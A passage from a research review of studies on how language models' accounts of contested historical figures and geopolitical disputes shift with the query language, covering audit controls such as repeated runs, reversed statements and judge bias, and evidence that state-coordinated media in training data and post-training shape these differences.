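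Agreement between languages also doesn't guarantee accuracy. One question was whether the United Nations tribunal had convicted Théoneste Bagosora, an organiser of the Rwandan genocide, of conspiracy to commit genocide. It had convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy. Only GPT-4o in English and Claude in French got this right. The other models were consistently wrong in both languages, so they would have passed a test of consistency alone.

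### Rival national accounts of one event

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tests which country's account of a historical event four language models favor. The researchers collected 109 events, each involving two powers from among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they wrote a neutral description and two national accounts, partly with the help of language models. The four models then chose one account, called both equally correct, or called both wrong.

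The two accounts often judge the same facts differently. On the Greek Civil War, the American account credits United States aid with defending Greek democracy, while the Soviet account calls the same aid interference in a popular struggle. A model that selects either account is therefore judging the intervention.

In English, GPT-4o-mini preferred the American account to the Chinese one for 11 of 14 events. Adding a request for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes had little effect. GPT-4o-mini's count rose to 12, and the other three models' counts changed by one event at most. When the prompt instead told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account for at least 13 of the 14 events.

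The researchers also translated the prompts into Russian, Chinese and French and concluded that the language made only a marginal difference. Their detailed results suggest it made a larger difference for some pairs of countries. The table shows how many times each model chose the Soviet account.

| Model | Soviet account over American, English (of 25) | Same, Russian | Soviet account over Chinese, English (of 29) | Same, Russian |
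|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| GigaChat-Max | 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

In all eight comparisons, the models move towards the Soviet account when prompted in Russian. For the events with the United States, the Soviet total for the four models rises from 18 to 29 out of 100. It is 20 in Chinese and 10 in French, so the increase seems specific to Russian. The result is less clear for the events with China, where the Soviet total rises from 26 to 40 out of 116 in Russian but also rises to 35 in Chinese. For the 11 events with Britain, only GPT-4o-mini moves towards the Soviet account.

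Differences of one or two events could easily be chance, and the same events recur in every row. But an effect that more than doubles a model's choices for the Soviet side is hard to call marginal. In French, Qwen and Llama mostly avoided choosing. Each called the American and Chinese accounts equally correct for 13 of 14 events, up from 6 in English.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found larger reversals on present-day disputes, such as those over Kashmir, the Kuril Islands and the Aegean islands. They asked seven models about seven disputes between parties that speak different languages, using both parties' languages to ask which side was right. The models switched sides between languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Archival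 evidence could not settle these questions because they are about what each side deserves.

In an apparent exception, all seven models sided with Ukraine over the 2022 invasion in both Russian and Ukrainian. But the Russian example that Alali and colleagues print is mistranslated, and asks roughly which side "took part" in the conflict instead of which side was justified. They used machine translation and thought errors unlikely. If other versions had the same error, the consistent support for Ukraine means less than it appears to.

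### Kind of claim or amount of text

These results suggest that models' answers vary less across languages on well-documented facts than on verdicts and credit. Their answers about Antonescu's responsibility and Stalin's knowledge of the famine hardly changed with the language, but they differed on Ceaușescu's welfare record, Popov's visibility and the choice between Cold War accounts.

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five models on factual questions and four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. Answers to the factual questions mostly followed the query language. On the disputes, a model's origin often mattered more than the query language, and the Korean model favored Korea in most languages.

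However, their factual questions were all about "your country", such as its name or dialing code. A model that answers +82 in Korean and +81 in Japanese is assuming a different country for the user or itself in each language, not contradicting itself about a fact. The same ambiguity arises when someone asks whether Stalin was good for "his country". These results don't count against the pattern, but they show how easily a question can create a difference between languages that is unrelated to the model's knowledge.

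Kim and Kim asked models about historical disputes, including those over the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, which both Koreans and Chinese claim as their heritage, and the "comfort women", whom the Japanese army forced into sexual slavery. Human readers scored the answers, which avoids the biases of model judges. The Korean model took no clear side in 12 of its 16 answers to open questions, but it took a side in 46 of 48 when asked for a historian's judgment, a true-or-false answer or a choice between countries. These formats therefore produce many verdicts that a user asking an open question would not see, and audits that rely on them probably overstate how often language changes a verdict in ordinary use. Kim and Kim used only 16 questions, each in four languages, and fairly small models, so the exact numbers matter less than the contrast between formats.

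A more serious challenge is that the facts that held steady are also the most written about. The Holocaust and the Holodomor have large literatures in many languages. In Khmer, a third of the answers to similar questions contained errors. The apparent difference between facts and verdicts could be at least partly due to how much text exists on each subject.

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, although it did not vary the query language. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions. Each entry pairs an account based on mainstream scholarship with a distorted one that a government or movement has promoted. The researchers turned every event into 11 tasks, such as a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post, and gave them to five models. Three model judges decided by majority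 whether each response was closer to the accurate account.

With neutral prompts, 10.6% to 31.6% of responses failed, depending on the model. Failure rates also varied widely by country. They were 11% for Germany and 12% for Russia, including the Soviet Union (about 75 events each), 18% for China (100 events), and 38% for Guinea (50 events, mostly little known outside the country). The researchers suggest that scarce documentation in English may be one reason. But they chose different events for each country, so some of the variation may come from the events themselves rather than from how much people have written about them.

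Most failures were problems of emphasis, and full endorsement of the distorted account made up at most 4.2% of any model's failed responses. Most models failed most often by softening or omitting the worst of what happened, while Grok 3 mini failed most often by treating both accounts as equally valid. Museum labels and social media posts failed more often than fact checks. When the prompt explicitly requested the distorted account, failure rates rose to between 81% and 97%. A user's framing can therefore affect failure rates more than the choice of model does, but the study does not separate the effect of framing from that of the language the user writes in.

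HistoricalMisinfo depends heavily on its three judges. They agreed on 78% of the pass-or-fail decisions, and their majority verdict matched that of five human raters on 86% of a sample of only 30 responses. No professional historians helped to write the reference accounts. The judges are instructed to fail a response that plays down a death toll but not one that exaggerates it. An answer that doubled the deaths in the Ukrainian famine could therefore pass, which would be a serious flaw in any test comparing the accuracy of Russian and Ukrainian answers.

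Almost none of this work covers Leopold. HistoricalMisinfo has no entries for Belgium or the Congo and only 12 events from before 1900, and none of the other studies includes a claim about his rule. If the amount of text in a language matters more than the kind of claim, even basic facts about the Congo Free State might vary between languages, particularly in Congolese languages such as Lingala. If the kind of claim matters more, models should give the same facts in every language and differ only in how they judge the "builder king".

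These studies cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because none varied the kind of claim and the amount of text separately. Most also used models from 2025 or earlier, which may have been less accurate in smaller languages than current models are. A better test would use the same person and the same languages for both claims that archives can settle and claims that they cannot. For Stalin, it could include questions about whether he signed execution lists, whether he intended the famine to kill Ukrainians, and whether he was good for the Soviet Union. It would then repeat the questions for someone about whom far less has been written.

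## Separating a language effect from noise and question wording

A model can score Stalin higher in Russian than in English without judging him differently. Its answers may vary from one run to the next, or a translator may have chosen a stronger word in the question. The model may agree more readily in one language, or use the ends of a rating scale more often. If another model grades the answers, it may give the Russian ones higher scores. An audit has to rule these out before reporting a language effect.

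### Random variation between runs

Chance is the easiest of these to measure, because an auditor only has to repeat the question in the same language. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked every model each question about disputes between the United States and China 64 times per language, changing only the stock phrases around the question. Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, the typical standard deviation within each set of 64 answers was 0.38 on a scale from −2 to +2.

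With that much variation, the difference between one Russian answer and one English answer has a standard deviation of about 0.54 (0.38 × √2), so a half-point gap could easily be chance. Averaging 64 answers in each language reduces this standard deviation to about 0.07.

But repeats show only how a model responds to one question. A model asked 64 times whether Stalin did more good than harm might respond differently if asked whether he strengthened the country. An audit therefore needs several questions about each person and several runs of each question.

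### Words that change strength in translation

The word "irrefutable" in the Romanian audit showed how much answers can depend on one adjective. Even careful translation leaves such differences. Guey and colleagues translated their statements into Mandarin and back, and settled the discrepancies by hand. One statement still describes China's alternatives to the dollar as a "destabilizing challenge to the global economy" in English and as a destructive shock in Mandarin. The Mandarin wording is harsher and so harder to agree with, which nudges Mandarin answers in China's favor. Another statement mentions "genuine human rights concerns" in English but omits "genuine" in Mandarin, which probably nudges answers the other way.

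Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, avoided translation by using the Swiss government's official referendum summaries, which are written for voters in German, French, Italian and Romansh. He gave models the summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Some of that inconsistency could be random, since each model voted only once per language on each summary.

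French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but models did not tend to change their votes between French and German on the referendums that divided the cantons. A model that answers differently in French is therefore not necessarily reflecting what French speakers think, although with only 48 referendums, the test could have missed a moderate correlation.

### A habit of saying yes or no

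In German, two of the models Barmettler tested rejected most referendums, and they rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 6% and Mistral on 17%. In Romansh, Mistral refused to answer 42% of the questions and voted yes on 82% of the rest. Its yes share falls to about 48% if refusals count as no. An auditor who asked only about progressive proposals might have concluded that Mistral was conservative in German and progressive in Romansh.

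In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models tend to agree, as people often do when answering surveys. He gave five models legal texts and asked about them in several ways, for example whether a clause was "valid" or "void", whether it was valid, and whether the model disagreed that it was valid. In English, the models leaned towards the word "no", in most cases even when "no" meant agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Changing a two-option question into a yes-or-no question raised GPT-4o's negative answers by 70% in English and 21% in Polish but lowered them by 24% in German. Braun used different texts in each language, which may explain some of the difference, but an auditor still can't assume that a yes-or-no question biases answers the same way in two languages.

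### Asking the same thing in reverse

Survey researchers deal with this by asking each question in both directions, and Guey and colleagues applied the method to models. One of their statements holds that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The reversed statement holds that it would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it. If a is a model's average agreement with a statement and r its average agreement with the reverse, both from −2 to +2, then

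net stance = (a − r) / 2

swing = |a + r| / 2

The *net stance* is the opinion that remains after the reversal. The *swing* is how strongly the model agrees or disagrees with both versions. A model that strongly agrees with both has a net stance of 0 and a swing of 2. A model that strongly agrees with one and strongly rejects the other has a net stance of +2 or −2 and a swing of 0.

Here is an invented example about Stalin:

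| | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with "He did more good than harm" | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Agreement with "He did more harm than good" | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Net stance | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Swing | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An auditor would report a language gap of 0.8 from the first question alone and no gap from the second alone. The real gap, measured by net stances, is 0.4. The other 0.4 in the first question's result arises because this model agrees more readily with anything in Russian.

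Some of the remaining 0.4 might appear in any language other than English. To check, the auditor asks both questions in a third language whose speakers have no particular stake in Stalin, such as Portuguese. If the net stance in Portuguese is −0.1, which is 0.1 higher than in English, that suggests a general non-English effect of 0.1 and leaves 0.3 that seems specific to Russian.

### What the US-China study found

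Guey and colleagues asked 11 models about seven topics in English and Mandarin, with questions worded in both directions. They collected 19,712 responses and scored each from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American). All 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points (range 0.49 to 1.32). This effect of language was about as large as the average difference between Chinese and American models (0.87 points).

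In Portuguese, the average shift towards China was only 0.12, and three of the 11 models didn't shift that way. Most of the Mandarin effect therefore seems specific to Mandarin. Portuguese is an imperfect control, though, because it shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English. The shift might have been larger in a language that differs from English as much as Mandarin does.

Reversing the statements makes the largest difference for Mistral Small, which agreed with most statements in both directions. Its average agreement was +1.22, but its net stance was practically neutral at +0.05. Qwen3.6 Plus disagreed more often than it agreed and had a net stance of −0.73. This contrast would not have been visible from agreement scores alone.

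The study's swing figures are less useful. The reported swing is 0.22 for both models, although Mistral agreed with both versions far more than that figure suggests. Agreeing with the first version counts as pro-American on four topics and pro-China on three, so most of the swing cancels out when the topics are averaged. This doesn't affect the net stances, but an audit of historical figures should calculate swing for each statement before averaging.

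Reversal also can't correct for a language in which models answer more strongly. From English to Mandarin, Grok 4.3's score on alternatives to the dollar went from −1.00 to −1.64, which looks like a move towards China, while its score on American chip restrictions went from +0.97 to +1.76, which looks like a move away. In both cases it took the same side on average but chose "strongly" more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same on these two topics. On other topics the position itself changed. Grok switched sides on China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment, for example, going from +1.12 to −1.63. The average shift of 0.84 combines both kinds of change, and reporting how often a model takes each side would help separate them.

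Reversal doesn't remove translation errors either, because the same mistranslated phrase appears in both versions. All seven topics are present-day disputes, so 0.84 is not an estimate for Mao.

### Judges that are kinder in some languages

Most answers in the US-China study were one of four fixed options, and only about 8% needed a judge. Every open-ended description of Stalin needs a judge, and judges add their own language effects.

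Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had models mark the same answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average marks given by four chat models differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most generously and the most strictly marked languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic received some of the highest marks, and French, Italian and Spanish some of the lowest. Marks tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web, perhaps because the models' judgments of what makes a good answer are less certain in those languages.

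Such differences matter most when an auditor applies a single pass mark across languages. In a safety test, one scoring model passed 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian answers with the same content. The model was good at picking the better of two answers in both languages, so the usual check on a scoring model, which tests that skill, would have missed the problem.

These marks measure the quality of an answer, not how favorably it describes someone, so the effect on favorability could be larger or smaller. Such an effect is a particular concern for the two-stage rating by Buyl and colleagues, where lenient marking may partly explain the high Arabic scores.

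Subtracting each language's average mark helps only partly. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, it reduced the differences in pass rates by 61% on average. Within a language, judges were also more lenient towards some answers than others, which no single correction can fix.

Asking a judge to compare two answers instead of marking each one doesn't solve the problem either. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four judges 419 pairs of answers in English and Chinese. The judges changed 11% to 14% of their verdicts when the language changed, and were less accurate in Chinese. They didn't generally prefer English. When Yin paired an English answer with its Chinese translation, they usually called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often than the English one.

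Few researchers check for this thoroughly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work or in languages with little training data. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Judges are probably most reliable in English, and *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that their verdicts in languages such as Arabic and Telugu often differed from their English verdicts.

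### Where the effect is small or irregular

Some studies with stronger controls have found smaller language effects, or effects with no common direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to +10. They asked every item four times each in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5's economic score was 4.8 points further right in French than in English, while GPT-5.2's was 1.7 points further left. Qwen-2.5's score hardly changed in either French or Spanish.

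To test the effect of wording, the researchers replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations, and 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained. They then paraphrased all three versions by translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5 had shifted 2.1 points to the right in Spanish with the official wording, but this shift disappeared with the paraphrases. Four of the five models were now clearly further left in Spanish than in English, up from one.

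Simply paraphrasing the English questionnaire moved four models' scores on the economic axis by 0.9 to 2.5 points, about as much as many of the switches between languages did. The models answered the two English versions in separate sessions, so wording may not explain the whole shift. A second political test also produced differences between languages, but for different models and partly in different directions. Language clearly affected the scores, but a statement such as "this model is more left-wing in Spanish" held only for a particular questionnaire.

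*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tested models on 239 statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, after excluding models whose answers were unstable. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report very few significant differences between languages in the six multilingual models that remained. Excluding unstable models probably removed many differences that were just noise. But these five languages are closely related and have plenty of training text, so the result may not extend to Russian or Chinese.

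The evidence closest to history comes from *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*. Four models scored the power of the state and of civil society in each decade of a country's history, from 0 to 10. They scored five of the countries, including China, Iran and France, again with prompts in a local language. The typical difference from the English scores was 0.3 to 0.5 points, and was largest for Iran. The scores also rose and fell at nearly the same times in both languages, including for China, whose scores cover all of Mao's rule.

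The method may have helped keep the differences small. The prompts defined each range of scores, and the models had to list the main events of a decade before scoring it. That leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether Mao was good for China. The comparison also averaged scores over the four models, so opposite shifts in individual models could have cancelled out.

### The minimum controls

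A credible audit of Stalin in Russian, Ukrainian and English would need at least the following:

1. About 20 runs of every question in each language. With the variation in the US-China study, chance differences between two averages would then have a standard deviation of about 0.12 on a scale from −2 to +2.
2. Around ten statements about him, each also asked in reverse, with net stance and swing calculated for each statement.
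3. Two wordings of every statement in each language, checked by native speakers. If rewording a statement in Russian moves the score as much as switching to English does, the auditor has not shown a language gap.
4. A control language whose speakers have little stake in Stalin. Portuguese would do for him and perhaps for Mao. For Leopold II in French, Italian would be a closer match.
5. For open answers, a set of identical descriptions translated into every language, to measure how differently the judge marks the same content. Human readers should also score a sample in each language.
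6. Separate results for each model and language, including refusals and the share of answers on each side.

Testing ten statements in two directions, two wordings and four languages, with 20 runs each, produces 3,200 short answers per model. The main results in the study of state and society took about 1,600 calls and cost roughly $15, so the native speakers would probably cost far more than the models.

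## Experiments on training data and later training

Even a well-controlled audit can show only that a model describes Mao more favorably in Chinese than in English, not why it does. The difference might come from pretraining, because Chinese text about Mao differs from English text about him, or from post-training. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. One traces differences between languages to government-controlled news, and the other concludes that bias for or against countries originates in post-training.

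### State-coordinated text in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that governments already influence chatbots they don't regulate, because developers train them on text from the web, which those governments have helped to fill. The researchers think this influence has so far been unintended. They ran six studies, five of them about China.

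The researchers began with two collections of *state-coordinated media*, news text that a government has scripted or selected. One holds about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that they had earlier traced to scripts from the central government. The other holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's doctrine.

In the first study, the researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl with 189 million Chinese documents. They compared documents by their five-word sequences and counted a match when the similarity reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold, and each judged that at least 85% involved copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

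The rate was much higher among documents that mention leaders or political institutions, where between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The leaders on the keyword list were Mao, Deng Xiaoping and Xi. The highest rate was for the plenums of the party's Central Committee, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website.

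These rates are weak evidence of how the matching documents judge Mao. The scripted articles date from 2012 or later, so most are probably about current politics. A web page could match because it reprints a report on a party congress that lists "Mao Zedong Thought" among the party's guiding doctrines. Many such pages in a model's training data would add approving mentions of Mao but no information about the famine.

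Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so for the second study the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked how closely they reproduced the rest. The models came close for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

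The models had probably seen the official phrases many times. These phrases do not seem to be easier to guess than the others, because when the researchers searched a sample of CulturaX for the same openings, the official phrases had more varied continuations.

### Adding state news to a small model

The presence of state text in training data doesn't prove that it changes a model's answers. To test that, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

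- One trained on scripted news.
- One trained on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, which they matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- One trained on ordinary Chinese web pages, without any that resembled state-coordinated text.

All three versions then received the same post-training, almost entirely in English. At ten points during this training, the researchers asked each version 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether the new answer or the original model's answer was more favorable to China.

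After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version won almost 80% of these comparisons in Chinese. It would have won about half if the extra training had no effect. The unscripted news and the ordinary web pages also made answers more favorable, but less so.

A win rate measures how often an answer is more favorable, but not by how much. The researchers' examples suggest that the change can be large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described China's system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news also answered no, and described China as a democracy.

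Ordinary web pages also had some effect, so part of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. The best evidence for the influence of official wording is the difference in effect between scripted and unscripted news, since both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar topics.

The effect also depended on the language of the question. It was strongest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, and then Korean. The last three share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers about China also became more favorable, but less so. Answers about other countries, including Russia, changed much less in any language. Some of the questions about Russia concerned Stalin.

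The experiment probably overstates what the same number of articles would do in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese text that a few thousand articles made up a large part of it. The articles also came last in pretraining, and later text tends to influence a model more. The effect was weaker when the researchers ran the post-training in Chinese instead of English, but it appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1.

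### The same questions to commercial models

The fourth study tested whether commercial models show the pattern expected if they had learned from such text. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer came from, chose the more favorable answer in each pair. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version of the question 75.3% of the time.

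This design avoids relying on judges who may grade more generously in some languages, although the translation could still alter the tone. On the control questions, which weren't about China, the raters chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time overall, but they clearly preferred the Chinese answer on some questions and the English answer on others.

In a second round, the researchers used model judges and a longer list of questions. The models answered nine questions about each of 26 leaders, including Mao, Stalin, Lenin and Churchill, such as whether he had done more good than harm. The table shows how often the judges found the answer to the question in Chinese more favorable to China, including its institutions and leaders.

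| Model | Chinese answer more favorable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The direction matches the Mandarin shift that Guey and colleagues found in 11 models. For questions about Russia and North Korea, the Chinese answer won 53.5% to 77.8% of the time, depending on the model. Scripted Chinese news had little effect on Llama 2's answers about other countries, so this result probably comes from other Chinese text, such as foreign reporting.

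These questions are more relevant to contested figures than most, but the published results combine all the questions about each country. Only nine of the 144 questions about China concern Mao, and a similarly small share of those about Russia concern Stalin. A model could treat Mao the same way in both languages and still produce the percentages in the table.

The fifth study used questions from real people. The researchers took 822 Chinese queries that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public record of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more from Chinese question-and-answer websites. The models were again more favorable in Chinese.

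In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted the model to write a text, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted an answer to a question, such as what Leninism, Stalinism, Trotskyism and Marxism had in common. Because so many users want finished texts, a slanted passage could easily reach readers who never used the chatbot.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media affects models in this way, the effect should also appear outside China. For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so each country's media probably dominate the text in that language. They asked four models about each country in its national language and in English. The lower a country's press freedom, the more often the models answered more favorably in its language than in English.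 In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the languages or were more favorable in English.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, their languages often have less text online. The researchers did rule out some other explanations. The pattern mostly held when they compared each language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It generally disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself, so a general tendency to be more positive in certain languages would not explain it.

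The study provides less evidence about individuals. Differences between countries were much smaller for questions about leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, especially in the Claude models, which often avoided judging politicians. The leaders were also all current, and included opposition figures. China, Russia and Belgium were not among the 37 countries. Ukraine was, but the study did not ask about Stalin in Ukrainian.

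Waight and colleagues have since rerun three of the studies with newer models for their project website. Every model still answered more favorably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the national language was −0.89. The newer models also completed official Chinese phrases far more often than the older ones.

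The rerun included DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that strongly favored China in both languages. Comparing only its Chinese and English answers would therefore understate its bias.

Similar evidence for Russian is only starting to appear. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports that Common Crawl contains material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. The Common Crawl finding matches the first of the Chinese studies, but it doesn't show that the material changes what models say about Stalin.

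### Base models and chat models

Bladon and Brinnae Bent compared seven base models with the chat models that the same developers made from them. Four of the developers are Chinese, two are American and one, Mistral, is French. The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries, then filled in the names of different countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace.

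Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a reversed version of the question, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the models usually named a different country each time. They then calculated:

score = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

A score of 0 is neutral, and a score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor.

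In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which was not significantly different from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of China. Post-training also moved the three Western models away from China and two other Chinese models towards it, while Yi, the remaining Chinese model, moved slightly away. Six of the seven models moved in the expected direction, but that could still be luck, since seven coin tosses would give a result at least this lopsided about one time in eight. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favoring China.

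The researchers then replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, so its preference doesn't seem to depend on information about a country's conduct. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, found that DeepSeek, another Chinese model, favored China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

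Mistral's chat model shifted further towards France than any other chat model when the prompt changed from English to French. It disfavored France in English (−1.46) and favored it in French (+0.45). However, in English it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%, so its English score reflects a small part of what it might have written.

Chinese prompts had no consistent effect on the chat models. The table shows how far each model's score moved towards China when the researchers switched the prompts from English to Chinese.

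| Model | Developer's country | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | +0.81 | +0.25 |

Five of the seven chat models moved towards China, which could easily be due to chance. Bladon and Bent also tested whether the chat models moved further than their base models had, and found no significant difference (p = 0.66), so they don't claim that post-training generally strengthens the effect of Chinese prompts.

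But all seven base models moved slightly towards China. If the direction were random, all seven would move the same way about once in 64 times. This suggests a small language gap existed before post-training, as Waight and colleagues would predict.

This evidence is weak because the base scores for Mistral and GLM are hard to interpret. The translations may also have contributed. The researchers had Claude translate the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style might itself favor China.

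### How far the two findings conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. Waight and colleagues compare one model's answers in two languages, while Bladon and Bent's main result comes from comparing a model before and after post-training in a single language. A model could acquire a general preference for its developer's country in post-training and still answer differently in Chinese and English because of its pretraining. Qwen's chat model illustrates how separate the two effects can be, since it favored China strongly in English and less strongly in Chinese.

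Each study also shows only what can cause bias, not how much each stage of training contributes to a current commercial chatbot's answers. Extra pretraining on state news was enough to change Llama 2's answers, and post-training was enough to make a neutral Qwen model favor China. Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training was responsible, or whether any developer had intended the result.

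The base models may also have been less neutral than they appeared. A base model continues text, and a multiple-choice question about an invented border incident may not make one letter much more likely than the other. The same model might write a thoroughly approving continuation of a Chinese article about Mao. Post-training could have revealed an existing preference rather than created one. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

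Forced choice affects the chat models' scores too. When the researchers let Qwen explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly. The seven chat models are also small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and larger ones may behave differently.

The choice of topics probably matters most for historical figures. Bladon and Bent used invented incidents, such as a clash with Canada, and left out subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen. A model can learn the official Chinese account of Mao in pretraining, but no such account exists for an invented incident. Pretraining could therefore explain more of a language gap about Mao than it does in these scenarios.

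An experiment that varied both pretraining and post-training would help show how much each stage contributes. Researchers would continue pretraining one base model with and without state text, then post-train each version in English, in Chinese or in both, and ask all the versions about Mao in both languages. The closest existing evidence is the Llama 2 result in which post-training in Chinese weakened the effect of scripted news. This suggests that the two stages interact.

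### Differences between Wikipedia's language editions

Wikipedia is another possible source of language gaps. Volunteers write each language edition separately, so the Russian article on Stalin may include different facts and cite different sources from the English one, or give the same events more or less space.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.04% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Other websites copy its text, so Waight and colleagues also searched the collection for passages that matched Wikipedia articles. A similar amount of state-coordinated text matched 12 times as many documents as the Wikipedia text did. These counts suggest that Wikipedia has little influence in Chinese, but they may understate its importance because developers can repeat text they consider reliable several times during training.

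Two of the same researchers, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had earlier compared Chinese Wikipedia with an encyclopedia that is run by the Chinese company Baidu and subject to censorship. They trained simple language models on each and found that the models associated democracy, freedom and events in Chinese history with different adjectives. An encyclopedia's content can therefore affect a model, at least one trained on little else.

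There is little direct evidence about biographies of contested figures. Article length did not explain the language effect that Guey and colleagues found for inventors, but length is a crude measure because a French article about Leopold II and an equally long Dutch one could devote very different amounts of space to the Congo. Researchers could test whether such differences matter by repeating the Llama 2 experiment with biographies from different editions instead of news.

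### Filtering the training data

If state text contributes to the gap, an obvious remedy is to remove it before training. The Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian state text out of the training data for TildeOpen, its open model for European languages. Measuring the effect on answers about Stalin would require comparing TildeOpen with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

The Chinese results suggest that such filtering is difficult. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched state-coordinated text came from a known government or news domain, so a list of banned websites would miss most of them. A filter that compares the text itself would catch more. But most matching pages share only some passages with an official article, so deleting whole pages would also remove unrelated text.

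Filtering also can't restore what censors have kept off the web. Removing official articles about Mao might make a larger share of the remaining Chinese text critical of him, but accounts of the famine that nobody could publish would still be missing.

Filtering training data also doesn't change what a chatbot finds when it searches the web. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which news outlets AI systems cite. When users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russian prompts led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts did. A model trained without any state text could still repeat state claims that it finds through search.

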